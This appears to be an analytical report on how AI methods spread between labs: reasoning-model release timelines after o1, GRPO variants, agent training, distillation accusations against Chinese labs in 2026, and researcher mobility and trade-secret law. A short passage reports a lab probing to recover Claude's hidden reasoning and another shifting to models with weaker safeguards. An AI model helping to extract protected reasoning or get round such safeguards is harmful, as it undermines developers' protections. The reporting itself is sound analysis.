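| Google | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 19 December 2024 | 3.2 |
| DeepSeek | R1 | 20 January 2025 | 4.3 |
| Moonshot | Kimi k1.5 | 20 January 2025 | 4.3 |
| xAI | Grok 3 | 17 February 2025 | 5.2 |
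| Anthropic | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 24 February 2025 | 5.4 |
| Mistral (not on the list of eight) | Magistral | 10 June 2025 | 8.9 |
| Meta | Muse Spark | April 2026 | about 19 |

The first rival followed after 2.3 months, and wide adoption came after 4.3 months, when Moonshot became the fifth lab. Moonshot had already shown two narrower reasoning models in late 2024. If those count, Google was the fifth lab and wide adoption came after 3.2 months.

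The earliest dates are based on how the models behaved, because their developers disclosed little about the training. DeepSeek published no technical account with R1-Lite-Preview, according to Maginative's *Chinese AI lab DeepSeek challenges OpenAI with new reasoning model*. But *Reasoning Revealed* reports that the model's accuracy on AIME rose from 21% with fewer than 1,000 tokens of reasoning to 66.7% with more than 100,000. OpenAI had shown the same relationship between reasoning length and accuracy for o1. In the documentation that Willison (2024) quotes in *Gemini 2.0 Flash "Thinking mode"*, Google says only that it trained the model to generate its thinking process.

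A stricter count would include only models whose developers described training them with reinforcement learning. DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi k1.5 would then be the first rivals, at 4.3 months. Alibaba would be the fifth lab, after xAI, with QwQ-32B, released on 5 March 2025. Willison (2025), in *QwQ-32B*, quotes the model's developers crediting reinforcement learning for results comparable to R1's. Wide adoption would then have taken 5.7 months, still under half a year.

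Hiding o1's raw reasoning gave OpenAI little lasting protection. DeepSeek and Google both let users read their models' full chains of thought, so within ten weeks of o1-preview's release anyone could study and train on long examples of such reasoning.

Meta took far longer than the others to release a flagship reasoning model, but the delay is weak evidence of how long the technique took to reach it, because its researchers had the method early. In February 2025 they published SWE-RL, which used GRPO to train a model on software repairs by comparing its proposed fixes with the ones programmers had made. *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025) reports that the model solved 41.0% of the problems in a standard test of real software bugs. Meta hired five of the researchers behind o1 that summer, according to TechCrunch, but did not release its flagship reasoning model until the following spring.

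### Copying, parallel work or leaks

Rivals might have followed so quickly because they copied what OpenAI had demonstrated, because they were already close to the same result, or because OpenAI's method had leaked.

The timing suggests that other labs copied OpenAI. No other listed lab released a comparable model in the ten months after the Q* report, and then three did so within 14 weeks of o1-preview. If each lab had been following its own schedule, we might expect at least one to have released such a model before o1-preview. *Google unveils its first Gemini 2.0 ‘reasoning’ AI model* (Albergotti, 2024) also states that Google's model used techniques pioneered by o1.

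Copying also took unusually little compute, because a lab could start from a base model it already had, whereas building a rival to GPT-4 had required a new pretraining run. DeepSeek later reported that training R1-Zero took about 198 hours on 512 GPUs. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took 4 × 10²⁴ operations in all, and pretraining its base model, V3, accounts for most of that.

Epoch AI has also heard that Anthropic reimplemented the method within about two weeks of o1's announcement. This is hearsay with no named source, though Epoch AI finds the figure believable. Two weeks would be enough for a short training run on a small set of maths problems. If the story is true, Anthropic had a working version for about five months before it released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and spent most of its 5.4-month delay building a product.

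There is also good evidence of parallel work. DeepSeek had GRPO by February 2024. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said in 2023 that Gemini would combine language models with some of the strengths of AlphaGo-type systems (quoted in *Possible OpenAI's Q* breakthrough*). In July 2024 Reuters reported that Google, Meta and Microsoft were experimenting with ways to improve reasoning. Academic researchers were getting close too. Nathan Lambert, of the non-profit institute AI2, found that reinforcement learning with checkable answers produced models that wrote things like "wait, let me check my work" (reported in *o1 a technical primer*).

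DeepSeek and Moonshot released R1 and k1.5 on the same day, so neither can have copied the other's paper. Both had found that they didn't need tree search or scores for individual steps. This might mean the simple approach was easy to find once a lab knew to look for it. TechCrunch makes a similar point about OpenAI, saying it combined known techniques instead of inventing new ones.

Leaks are the hardest to assess. Buck and Anders write that staff at some AI companies closely follow rumours about their competitors, and that they often hear gossip about one company from friends at another. The Strawberry report gave any lab two months' notice that OpenAI was working on post-training and something like STaR. But if a leak had been detailed enough to replace experiments, a rival model would probably have appeared sooner.

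Buck and Anders have also heard that OpenAI wrongly assumed the other companies already knew about reinforcement learning on chains of thought. They give no source for this either. If this is true, at least some of OpenAI's rivals learned what they needed from o1's launch.

Most plausibly, rivals had nearly all the pieces and learned from OpenAI's demonstration which ones to combine and that doing so was worth the cost. Neither the pieces nor the demonstration would have been enough alone. DeepSeek had the algorithm for seven months without producing a model like o1, and a lab with no experience of reinforcement learning could not have built R1-Lite-Preview in ten weeks. Public evidence cannot rule out the alternative that Google or another lab was already testing a reasoning model and released it early because OpenAI had gone first.

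### What changed once DeepSeek published

DeepSeek released R1's weights under a licence that let anyone use them commercially and train new models on R1's outputs. *DeepSeek Sharpens Its Reasoning* notes that DeepSeek's paper also described the training in detail. OpenAI's announcement had given well-staffed labs enough to work from, but DeepSeek's paper made the method accessible to students as well.

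Within a week Jiayi Pan and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, released TinyZero, which applied the approach to an arithmetic game in which players combine given numbers to reach a target. They reported that a model with 3 billion parameters learned to check and revise its attempts, and that the computing cost about $30. Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, started Open-R1, a public effort to rebuild the parts DeepSeek hadn't released, including the training data and code.

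These projects confirmed that the method worked, but they didn't produce frontier models. They used small base models that other companies had pretrained, and they trained on narrow tasks. *DeepSeek-R1* didn't make it cheaper to obtain the things it lists as requirements: a capable pretrained model, hard questions, a reliable way to check the answers and enough computing power.

By October 2025, *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) described GRPO as popular because of its efficiency and R1's success. The paper used a variant called DAPO, which fixes the problem in the worked example above by discarding any question for which the model's answers are all right or all wrong. Another common change gives every token the same weight. The original GRPO averages over the tokens in each answer first, so a token in a 1,000-token answer counts for a tenth as much as one in a 100-token answer. *PrAg-PO* (2026)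 reports that most open software libraries for reinforcement learning have adopted this change, so developers now get the improvement without needing to know about it, as PyTorch users did with FlashAttention.

Researchers still measure new methods against GRPO. *Improving Reasoning with Rollout Agreement for Group-Based Policy Optimization* (October 2026) reports a variant that beat it by an average of six points across five maths tests. The experiment used a model with 1.5 billion parameters, trained for just over 11 hours. No closed lab has confirmed whether it uses GRPO or something better, so the algorithm's popularity in published research may not reflect what the leading labs do.

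### Agent training and parallel reasoning

The method in R1's paper suits questions whose answers a computer can check quickly. The next step was to train models to use tools on long tasks, such as browsing the web or repairing a large program. Each attempt can involve many actions, and the reward may come only at the end.

DeepSeek had not solved this when it published R1. R1 couldn't use a search engine or a calculator, and it was not much better than V3 at software engineering. *DeepSeek-R1* attributes the small gain in software engineering to slow evaluation. Checking a numerical answer takes almost no time, but running a large program's tests takes much longer, and training has to wait for thousands of such results.

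OpenAI was well ahead in training agents. An internal document that Reuters saw in May 2024 described plans for models that would browse the web autonomously to do "deep research", and a special dataset for training them. OpenAI released a product called deep research on 2 February 2025 and said it had trained the underlying model with reinforcement learning on browsing tasks. Google already had a product of the same name, but had not described training it this way. Moonshot released Kimi-Researcher, trained end to end with reinforcement learning, in June 2025, four and a half months after OpenAI's release. DeepSeek did not describe large-scale agent training until its V3.2 report in December 2025.

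| Step | First public sign | First documented rival | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning on checkable questions | OpenAI, September 2024 | DeepSeek and Moonshot, January 2025 | 4.3 months |
| Reinforcement learning on long browsing tasks | OpenAI, February 2025 | Moonshot, June 2025 | 4.5 months |

By this measure, agent training reached its first rival about as fast as reasoning had. The second row is less reliable because Anthropic and Google were also improving their agents in early 2025 without explaining how, and either could have been first. DeepSeek followed OpenAI by ten weeks in reasoning, but it published its agent training ten months after OpenAI released deep research.

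Agent training may spread more slowly among labs with less money, even though the equations are public. *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026), for example, applies a modified GRPO to models that call tools while solving maths problems. The expensive part is the training environments, which are simulated computers, websites and code repositories where a model can practise and a program can judge the result. Rivals can see that a finished agent works, but not the environments used to train it. In April 2026 Epoch AI argued that labs with less compute would probably have to build this infrastructure and do the reinforcement learning themselves, even if they also learned from a stronger model's outputs.

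Disappointing results can stay private even longer. Buck and Anders believe that OpenAI staff knew well before outsiders that scaling up reinforcement learning on multi-step agent tasks would not by itself produce massive gains in capability. A successful method eventually appears in a product that rivals can test, but a lab that discovers a limit has nothing to release, so its competitors may need months and a lot of computing power to find the same limit.

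Parallel reasoning, in which a system works on several lines of thought at once and selects or combines the best, appeared at several labs at almost the same time. xAI released Grok 4 Heavy in July 2025, Google released Gemini 2.5 Deep Think on 1 August, and TechCrunch reported that month that OpenAI had used a similar approach in the experimental model that reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

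OpenAI and Google announced their Olympiad results days apart, so neither could have built its system in response to the other's announcement. *Google and OpenAI get 2025 IMO gold* reports that OpenAI announced first, right after the closing ceremony, and Google waited until the following Monday. Scientific American (2025) reports that a three-person team at OpenAI began the project a few months before the contest, and the final sprint took two months, according to Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math*. The team built on OpenAI's existing work on training and on running models for hours instead of seconds.

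The delay between labs is weak evidence of how quickly the idea spread in this case, because the basic idea was public well before any of these releases. OpenAI had already reported in its o1 announcement that taking the most common of 64 answers raised the AIME score from 74% to 83%, and that choosing the best of 1,000 with a trained scoring model raised it to 93%. Labs later developed a way for one system to coordinate the attempts. Moonshot took this further in January 2026 with Kimi K2.5, which it trained with reinforcement learning to divide a task among up to 100 copies of itself. It published an outline of the method with the model, about six months after Grok 4 Heavy. xAI, Google and OpenAI have disclosed much less about how their systems divide the work.

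## Distillation: training on a rival model's answers

Distillation lets a lab benefit from a rival's model from the day it goes on sale, without knowing how the rival trained it. During 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and the US government accused most leading Chinese developers of doing this on a large scale.

### Two meanings of the word

Before a language model writes a token, it gives a probability to every token in its vocabulary, which usually has more than 100,000 of them. In the strict sense, introduced by Hinton, Vinyals and Dean in 2015, distillation trains a "student" model to match all of the "teacher" model's probabilities. Training minimizes this quantity:

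loss = −Σ p(x) · log q(x)

Here p(x) is the teacher's probability for token x, q(x) is the student's, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. In the loose sense of distillation, the student has only the text the teacher wrote, so if the teacher chose token x*, the loss is −log q(x*).

Suppose the teacher gives "big" a probability of 0.5, "large" 0.3 and "huge" 0.2, and writes "big". Strict distillation gives the student all three numbers. Loose distillation treats "big" as the only right answer, so the student would need many samples of the same sentence to learn that "large" was also a good choice.

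A developer can use the strict form on its own models. Meta, for example, trained some of its Llama 4 models this way alongside a much larger one that was still in training. Outsiders can use it on an open-weight model, because they can run the model themselves and read its probabilities. Customers of a closed model get only its text, which rules out the strict form, as Nathan Lambert of AI2 explains in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* He says "synthetic data" would be a better name for what people now call distillation.

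### How much R1's answers helped smaller models

DeepSeek ran the best public test of the loose form of distillation in January 2025. It used R1 to prepare about 800,000 examples and fine-tuned several of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models on them. Epoch AI describes this as distillation in the strict sense, but DeepSeek's paper describes ordinary fine-tuning on text. The scores are for AIME, MATH (a broader set of mathematics problems) and GPQA (graduate-level science questions).

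| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Distilled Qwen 32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Distilled Qwen 14B | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Distilled Qwen 7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Distilled Qwen 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

Even the smallest student beat GPT-4o's 12% on AIME. But that student scored little better than chance on GPQA, where guessing among the four options gets 25%. Mathematical habits seem to fit into a small model much better than scientific knowledge.

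DeepSeek also trained the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model with large-scale reinforcement learning instead of R1's answers. It reached 47% on AIME, against 72.6% for the distilled version. For a lab without a very strong base model, training on R1's answers worked better than copying R1's training method.

In April 2026 Epoch AI used these scores and some other evidence to estimate how much compute distillation saves. The R1 results imply a saving of several times on GPQA and of more than a hundredfold on MATH, a difference large enough to make any single benchmark suspect. AI2's Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training tokens, but distillation was only one part of its recipe. OpenAI's "mini" models are probably several times smaller than the models they learned from, and people comparing answers preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time. From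 all this, Epoch AI guesses that distillation can save several-fold in compute across a broad range of tasks, which would narrow a tenfold disadvantage without closing it. It gives four caveats:

- Small students lose abilities, and Epoch AI would be surprised if a model a hundred times smaller than its teacher kept the same broad range.
- Distilled models may do well on particular benchmarks and worse in general, especially at recalling facts.
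- Leading labs could keep their strongest models to themselves or to selected customers.
- Reasoning across many kinds of task still seems to need large-scale reinforcement learning by the follower.

The estimate is rough. One of its sources measures tokens and another measures parameters, and neither converts neatly into compute.

### The accusations of 2026

Soon after R1 came out, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of training on its models' hidden reasoning. It repeated the charge on 12 February 2026 in a memo to the US House of Representatives' committee on China. In the memo, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of trying to "free-ride" on the work of American labs (Taipei Times, 2026, quoting a Bloomberg report).

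Eleven days later, Anthropic said in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had together made more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models, in breach of its terms. None of the three had replied publicly when TechInformed published *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*. In September, Anthropic accused seven Chinese labs in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) and gave new figures for five of them.

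| Lab | Alleged in February | Alleged in September | Capabilities sought, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million in 14 days of July | Reasoning, grading of answers, replies to politically sensitive questions |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million, May to July | Tool use, coding, data analysis, computer use, vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | No figure | Coding by agents, tool use |
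| Alibaba | Not named | Over 151 million, May to July | Reasoning, software engineering, long agent tasks |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | Not named | Over 3.4 million in 17 days of June and July | Reasoning, cybersecurity |
| Xiaomi | Not named | Over 400,000 in 20 days of March and April | Coding sessions, grading of answers |

The seventh lab was SenseTime. Anthropic says it attributed the activity with high confidence, partly by matching details of the requests to named researchers and to MiniMax's public product plans. But Anthropic hasn't published the request logs, and it competes with these companies and supports limits on selling them chips. An exchange also isn't always a training example. Anthropic alleges that Moonshot and DeepSeek answered some of their own customers' questions with Claude's replies, and that Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean data it already had.

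Lambert thought the 150,000 DeepSeek exchanges in the February figures would have a negligible effect on its next model and were probably a small team's experiment. At 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, he put the total for Moonshot and MiniMax at 150–400 billion tokens, enough to improve a model's post-training meaningfully. By comparison, AI2 used 20 billion tokens for the equivalent stage of Olmo 3. Even the top of Lambert's range is under 3% of the text DeepSeek used to pretrain V3. At the same length per exchange, Alibaba's alleged 151 million exchanges would total 1.5–3.8 trillion tokens, a much more significant amount.

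In a memo of 23 April, the White House science director, Michael Kratsios, accused foreign entities based mainly in China of industrial-scale distillation campaigns, but wrote that the resulting models "do not replicate the full performance of the original", as Asia Times reports. On 22 July he accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable model to build Kimi K3, according to SiliconANGLE's *Senior White House official accuses Moonshot AI* (2026). OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that week that it was too early to tell whether Moonshot had trained on OpenAI's outputs (The Next Web's *OpenAI’s Brockman Says Kimi K3 Is ‘Pretty Good,’ Won’t Confirm Distillation*). By 30 September OpenAI had accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation, as Ruberry (2026) reports in *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*.

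There is little public evidence for the Fable claim. Anthropic's September account describes Moonshot sending requests mainly to Opus, an older line of models, and the only attempt on Fable it describes was by Zhipu. Lambert, in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, thinks Fable 5 came out too late to have affected Kimi K3.

China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the charge against Moonshot. It argues, in CSET's translation *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*, that Chinese models come out too soon after American ones for copying to explain them, and that many American companies distil Chinese models. The timing is some evidence against the claim that Moonshot copied the newest model, but not against the claim that it trained on older ones. Anthropic reports that when it released a new Claude model during MiniMax's campaign,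 MiniMax moved nearly half its requests to that model within 24 hours.

A little evidence comes from sources other than the accusers. Researchers can compare the words and phrases a model overuses with those overused by the models it may have been trained on. Epoch AI notes that, by this method, DeepSeek seems to have switched from OpenAI's outputs to Google's, but it is unsure how much weight to give the result. Some Chinese models have also identified themselves as Claude, which Lambert attributes to fine-tuning on Claude's text. Either sign could come partly from AI-written web pages that a lab collected by accident.

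### Does the technique come with the answers?

Distillation mostly doesn't spread algorithmic innovations between labs. Training on a million of Claude's answers can make a model better at writing code, but the answers don't reveal Anthropic's training algorithm, architecture, practice environments or how it scored attempts. A lab that had only the answers could imitate this year's Claude, but would need new answers to imitate the next one.

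The follower still needs its own reinforcement learning, because in that stage a model has to learn from its own attempts, which another model's answers can't replace. Lambert points out that generating those attempts takes most of the compute, which the follower has to pay for. Beren (2026) argues in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* that the hard parts are building varied environments, stopping the model from exploiting flaws in the scoring, and coping with unreliable checks. He isn't a neutral observer, because he works at Zyphra, an AI company that also distils from other models, but R1-Zero's improvement without worked examples supports his argument.

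Distillation helps a lab use a technique it already has. Reinforcement learning can't start until the model sometimes succeeds, and a few examples from a stronger model can get it to that point. Beren calls this a "cold start" and says a lab could instead generate many attempts, keep the correct ones and fine-tune on those, which would take more compute. Lambert thinks a stronger model's examples are most useful when a lab enters a new field, such as research-level physics, where American models are far ahead.

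Besides providing answers to train on, a stronger model can help with other parts of a lab's research. Anthropic alleges that DeepSeek had Claude grade answers, which would let Claude supply the rewards for reinforcement learning, and that Alibaba used Claude to help build training environments and study new architectures. Such help could speed up a lab's research considerably, but it reveals little about how Anthropic trained Claude.

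Of all a model's outputs, its raw reasoning comes closest to revealing how it was trained. Even so, the samples of raw reasoning that OpenAI published with o1 showed rivals what behavior to aim for but not what reward had produced it.

In September the NSA, CISA and FBI reached a much stronger conclusion than Lambert or Beren. Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026) reports that their joint advisory named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* reports that the agencies considered distillation central to the labs' efforts, not just a supplement. The volume of requests supports the view that the labs found distillation valuable, but it can't show that they depend on it. A lab would also use distillation heavily if it were merely cheaper than paying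 experts to write examples, which is what Beren thinks is happening. Lambert expects distillation's share of the final performance to keep falling as labs spend more on reinforcement learning.

If distillation is worth several times more compute, it badly distorts comparisons between labs, as Buck and Anders warn. A rough calculation shows how large the distortion could be. If two labs have equal compute, the follower might trail by four months on benchmarks while distillation cuts the compute it needs by a factor of three. Historically, better algorithms have halved the compute needed every eight months, so a threefold saving is worth about 13 months of progress. The follower's own methods would then be about 17 months behind, not four. But Chinese labs have less compute than their American rivals, which makes their algorithms look worse than they are, and the historical rate may not apply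 to post-training. Distillation also doesn't distort comparisons of architecture. DeepSeek's latent attention, for example, is in its model files and could not have come from training on Claude's text.

### Hidden reasoning and restricted models

OpenAI showed users only summaries of o1's reasoning from its release in September 2024. Google later hid Gemini's reasoning too, and Lambert thinks fear of distillation was the likely cause. By September 2026 Anthropic was also summarizing Claude's reasoning, because a summary is less useful for training another model. Fine-tuning works much better with the full reasoning than with the final answer alone.

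It has worked only in part. Anthropic describes one lab that sent more than 12,000 requests to test whether it could recover Claude's full reasoning. The great majority failed, but some succeeded, and the lab used those for a larger campaign. Anthropic has since added further protections, including one with Fable 5.1, and hasn't reported how well they work. The number of exchanges it counted also rose steeply between February and July, although better detection may account for some of the increase.

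Restricting the strongest models seems to work better. Anthropic has seen no distillation attempts against Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, which the general public can't use. Safeguards on a public model can also help. Zhipu tried to distill Fable's cybersecurity skills, gave up when the safeguards spoiled the results, and turned to Opus 4.6 and another American lab's best model because it judged their safeguards weaker. One lab's defences may therefore just send a follower to a competitor's model. A lab that restricts a model also gives up revenue, and Lambert doubts that any leading lab will soon stop selling direct access to its models.

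In November 2026 there were signs that the combined pressure was slowing Chinese developers. The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026) attributes delays in releasing models, including Z.ai's GLM-5.5, to stronger blocks by OpenAI and Anthropic and to new American rules on renting overseas data centres. The blocks and the rules came at about the same time, so the effect of the blocks alone can't be measured from the delays. Moonshot expects the usual six months between its major releases to stretch to 12 or more if it loses all its overseas computing power, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

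Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* predicts that a complete end to distillation would be a temporary setback and would hurt independent labs more than large technology companies with their own data. That would put Moonshot and DeepSeek at greater risk than Alibaba, even though Alibaba accounts for most of the exchanges Anthropic counted.

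## Employees who change labs, and the law on what they may take with them

A lab that trains on a rival's answers learns little about how the rival produced them. A researcher who worked on the rival's model knows far more, and in California can join a competitor within days of leaving. The law forbids that researcher to take files, but it can do little to stop them from using what they remember, which is enough to reproduce many techniques.

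### What a researcher knows that a paper leaves out

A paper mostly describes the version of a method that worked. Its authors also remember the versions that failed, and this knowledge can be more useful to a new employer because it can then avoid repeating those experiments. The RAND study by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues counts knowing what doesn't work as part of an algorithmic insight, and notes that people can share some insights in a 30-minute call. If Buck and Anders are right that OpenAI's staff learned early about the limits of reinforcement learning on agent tasks, anyone who left for a rival could have passed this on in a sentence.

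Engineers can take settings to a new lab nearly as easily. Google published its finding that only the router in a mixture-of-experts model needs 32-bit numbers, but a lab that wanted to keep such a detail secret would have to rely on every engineer who knew it never to mention it to a new colleague.

Experience with large training runs is harder to put into words. Meta reported that hardware failures forced at least 35 manual restarts in the two months it spent training OPT-175B. Its engineers also had to decide how to respond when the loss suddenly jumped, for example by going back to an earlier saved copy of the model or continuing with smaller adjustments. Someone who has made these decisions before will probably make them faster and waste less chip time, but can't pass on that skill in a conversation, so a lab that wants it has to hire the person.

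An employee who wants to take a frontier lab's code or documents has to copy them, since the code alone runs to millions of lines and nobody can memorise it. Copying usually leaves a record, and a court can order the return of what was taken. The code gives a rival the exact implementation, though parts of it may work only with the original lab's chips and internal software.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that a stolen training recipe is worth little without the compute, data and engineers to use it. Other frontier labs have all three, so they are the employers that can benefit most from what a new hire knows.

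### How many people move

Meta's recruiting drive in the summer of 2025 is the best-known example. An internal memo of 30 June named 11 recruits to its new Superintelligence Labs, seven of them from OpenAI. By August, according to the *Wall Street Journal*, Meta had hired more than 50 AI researchers and engineers and paused its hiring. *Wired* reported that two recruits went back to OpenAI within weeks, so some knowledge may also have passed from Meta to OpenAI.

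Founders and senior researchers move too. Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI and the lead author of its PPO algorithm, joined Anthropic in August 2024 and left about six months later for Thinking Machines Lab, started by OpenAI's former technology chief, Mira Murati. In January 2026 three senior researchers at Thinking Machines, including its co-founder Barret Zoph, returned to OpenAI.

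The venture capital firm SignalFire published retention figures in May 2025, just before Meta's hiring drive. Anthropic had kept 80% of its staff to the end of their second year, Google DeepMind 78%, OpenAI 67% and Meta 64%. Engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as to leave Anthropic for OpenAI.

Even good retention only partly protects a secret that many people know. If ten people know a technique and leave independently at these average rates, the chance that at least one leaves within six months is about 63% at OpenAI's rate and about 43% at Anthropic's. Not everyone who leaves joins a competitor, and labs may give people working on an important secret unusually good reasons to stay. But colleagues often leave together, and more than ten people usually have to know a technique before a lab can use it in a large model.

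### Moves that can be tied to a technique

Noam Shazeer proposed multi-query attention at Google in 2019 and left in 2021 to co-found the chatbot company Character.AI. In June 2024 Character.AI wrote that it used multi-query attention throughout its models, although most open-weight developers had by then settled on the grouped-query version. Google rehired Shazeer two months later as part of a licensing deal reportedly worth $2.7 billion. The technique moved with its inventor, but it was never a secret, because he had published it. He probably brought Character.AI the confidence and skill to build a whole service around an idea that Meta still hadn't adopted when it released its first LLaMA.

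The link is weaker for Anthropic. Its founders included Jared Kaplan, who led the work on scaling laws, and Tom Brown, first author of the GPT-3 paper. In December 2021, within a year of its founding, Anthropic described experiments on a 52-billion-parameter model. EleutherAI had the same published papers to work from and reached only 20 billion parameters in February 2022. Experience of training GPT-3 must have helped Anthropic, but so did the $124 million it raised in May 2021, whereas EleutherAI relied on borrowed chips.

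Meta recruited five people from the o1 team and later built a reasoning model. This suggests that the recruits helped but doesn't prove it, because Meta's own researchers already had the method. The recruits may have known how to make it work at a much larger scale, or Meta may have just needed more time.

### Non-competes and waiting periods

A non-compete agreement bars an employee from working for a rival for a set period after leaving. Section 16600 of California's Business and Professions Code voids nearly all such agreements, with exceptions mainly for people selling a business. Since 2024, state law has applied this rule regardless of where the employee signed the contract. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all have their headquarters in California, so they can't use non-competes to keep most of their researchers from joining one another.

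English courts will enforce a non-compete if it goes no further than is reasonable to protect the employer's legitimate interests. *Business Insider* reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind's non-competes in London barred some staff working on Gemini from joining a competitor for six months, and some senior researchers for a year, while DeepMind kept paying them. Nando de Freitas, a former DeepMind research director who had moved to Microsoft, wrote publicly that DeepMind staff contacted him every week, desperate to escape these terms. DeepMind said it used non-competes selectively.

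A wait of that length could matter. Six labs, from DeepSeek to Anthropic, released reasoning models within five and a half months of o1-preview. A researcher who knew the method and began a six-month wait on the day of its release would have joined a new lab after all six had released their models. After a year's wait, much of what a researcher remembers about settings and failed experiments would also be out of date, though they would keep their general skill at running large experiments. But DeepMind can impose these waits only on its British staff, and a rival can still hire its Californian staff immediately.

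### What trade-secret law protects

Without non-competes, labs in California have to rely on trade-secret law. Under the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, a company must show that the information was valuable because it was secret, that it took reasonable steps to protect it, and that someone acquired, disclosed or used it improperly. The Act allows independent discovery and reverse engineering, so a lab does not break the Act by working out a rival's method from the behaviour of a new model.

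Some American states let a company argue that a former employee's new job is so similar to the old one that they will inevitably use the company's secrets. California rejects this argument, according to the lawyer Sarah Tishler's article *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation* (Beck Reed Riden). A state appeals court reasoned in 2002 that accepting it would turn every employment contract into a non-compete. Another ruled in 2010 that merely possessing a secret isn't misappropriation, so the company has to show that the defendant acquired, disclosed or used it.

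These rules leave the most portable knowledge almost unprotected in practice. Trade-secret law can cover the knowledge that a method fails, because finding out may have been expensive. But if a researcher quietly leaves an experiment out of a new lab's plans because they remember it failing at the old one, the old employer would have to prove why its competitor didn't run that experiment.

### The disputes so far

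Lawyers quoted in Law360's *In AI Race, Trade Secret Suits Become Popular Safeguard* attribute the growing number of trade secret lawsuits to fierce competition for engineers and the lack of other legal protection for AI technology. The main cases mostly concern copied files.

| Case | Material allegedly taken | Latest reported position |
|---|---|---|
| xAI v. Xuechen Li | Grok's source code | Restraining order and FBI investigation, September 2025 |
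| xAI v. OpenAI | Source code and data-centre plans | Dismissed in June 2026, with no right to amend |
| Apple v. OpenAI | Internal Apple documents | Filed in July 2026 and still open in November |
| OpenAI's countersuit against Apple | Plans for unreleased devices | Reported in November 2026; Apple denies the claims |
| United States v. Linwei Ding | Google's designs for AI chips and data-centre systems | Jury convicted him in January 2026 |

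Li was one of xAI's first engineers. In 2025, xAI sued him for breach of his confidentiality agreement, misappropriation of trade secrets, unlawful computer access and fraud. It alleges that he sold about $7 million of shares, resigned three days later, and afterwards admitted in writing, with a criminal lawyer present, that he had taken secrets (*Complaint*, 2025; summarised in Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Researcher Stole Trade Secrets to Take To OpenAI, Suit Says*, 2025). The FBI searched his home, car and hotel room the day before xAI filed the suit. When xAI asked where the data had gone, Li invoked his right not to incriminate himself. In June 2026, Tishler still described the theft as alleged.

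Li had accepted a job at OpenAI, but a judge temporarily barred him from starting, and OpenAI withdrew the offer. This protected xAI's code but weakened its separate case against OpenAI, because Li never worked there and had no chance to use the code in OpenAI's systems. xAI also pointed to seven other employees who had left for OpenAI around the same time. One of them, Jimmy Fraiture, had allegedly copied source code to his own device. OpenAI replied that he had deleted it before he joined.

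Judge Rita Lin dismissed the case in February 2026 because xAI had described what its former employees did but not what OpenAI did. She then refused xAI's request for a six-month pause to investigate, ruling that it should have investigated before suing (Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Denied Pause to Investigate in Tossed Suit Against OpenAI* (2026)). xAI's next complaint argued that OpenAI's questions about Li's past projects were an attempt to obtain secrets. Lin considered the questions a routine part of hiring and worried that a ruling for xAI would put any employer at risk for asking about a candidate's previous work (Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026)). On 15 June she ended the case, calling further attempts "futile" (South China Morning Post's *US judge dismisses Musk’s xAI trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026)).

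After Lin's ruling, a former employer needs evidence of more than an ordinary conversation about past work, and a short technical discussion seldom leaves such evidence. Lin did not, however, rule that candidates may reveal secrets in interviews.

If xAI had got further, it would have had to prove that OpenAI used its code. Tishler compares this with a 2019 case in which a former chief executive of the self-driving car company WeRide started a competitor. The competitor demonstrated advanced driving ten weeks after another employee had left WeRide. An expert testified that it couldn't have developed this independently that quickly, and the judge found the evidence strong enough for a preliminary injunction. The same argument would be much weaker between frontier labs, because they routinely match each other within a few months. DeepSeek announced its first reasoning model slightly less than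 ten weeks after o1-preview, and nobody has needed stolen files to explain it.

The two Apple disputes have little to do with training methods. Apple accuses former employees of emailing themselves internal information before they joined OpenAI. In a countersuit, OpenAI alleges that one of its former employees moved dozens of documents to his personal devices and then presented OpenAI's product plans to senior Apple staff (Hines 2026, *OpenAI fires back at Apple with trade secrets countersuit*). Apple calls the countersuit an attempt to distract from its own case.

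Linwei Ding's case is the most serious, but it also concerned hardware and infrastructure more than algorithms. According to the US Department of Justice, Ding, a software engineer at Google, copied confidential files to a personal cloud account in 2022 and 2023 while secretly working with two Chinese technology companies. The files described Google's chips and the software that makes thousands of them work together. A San Francisco jury convicted him of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade-secret theft.

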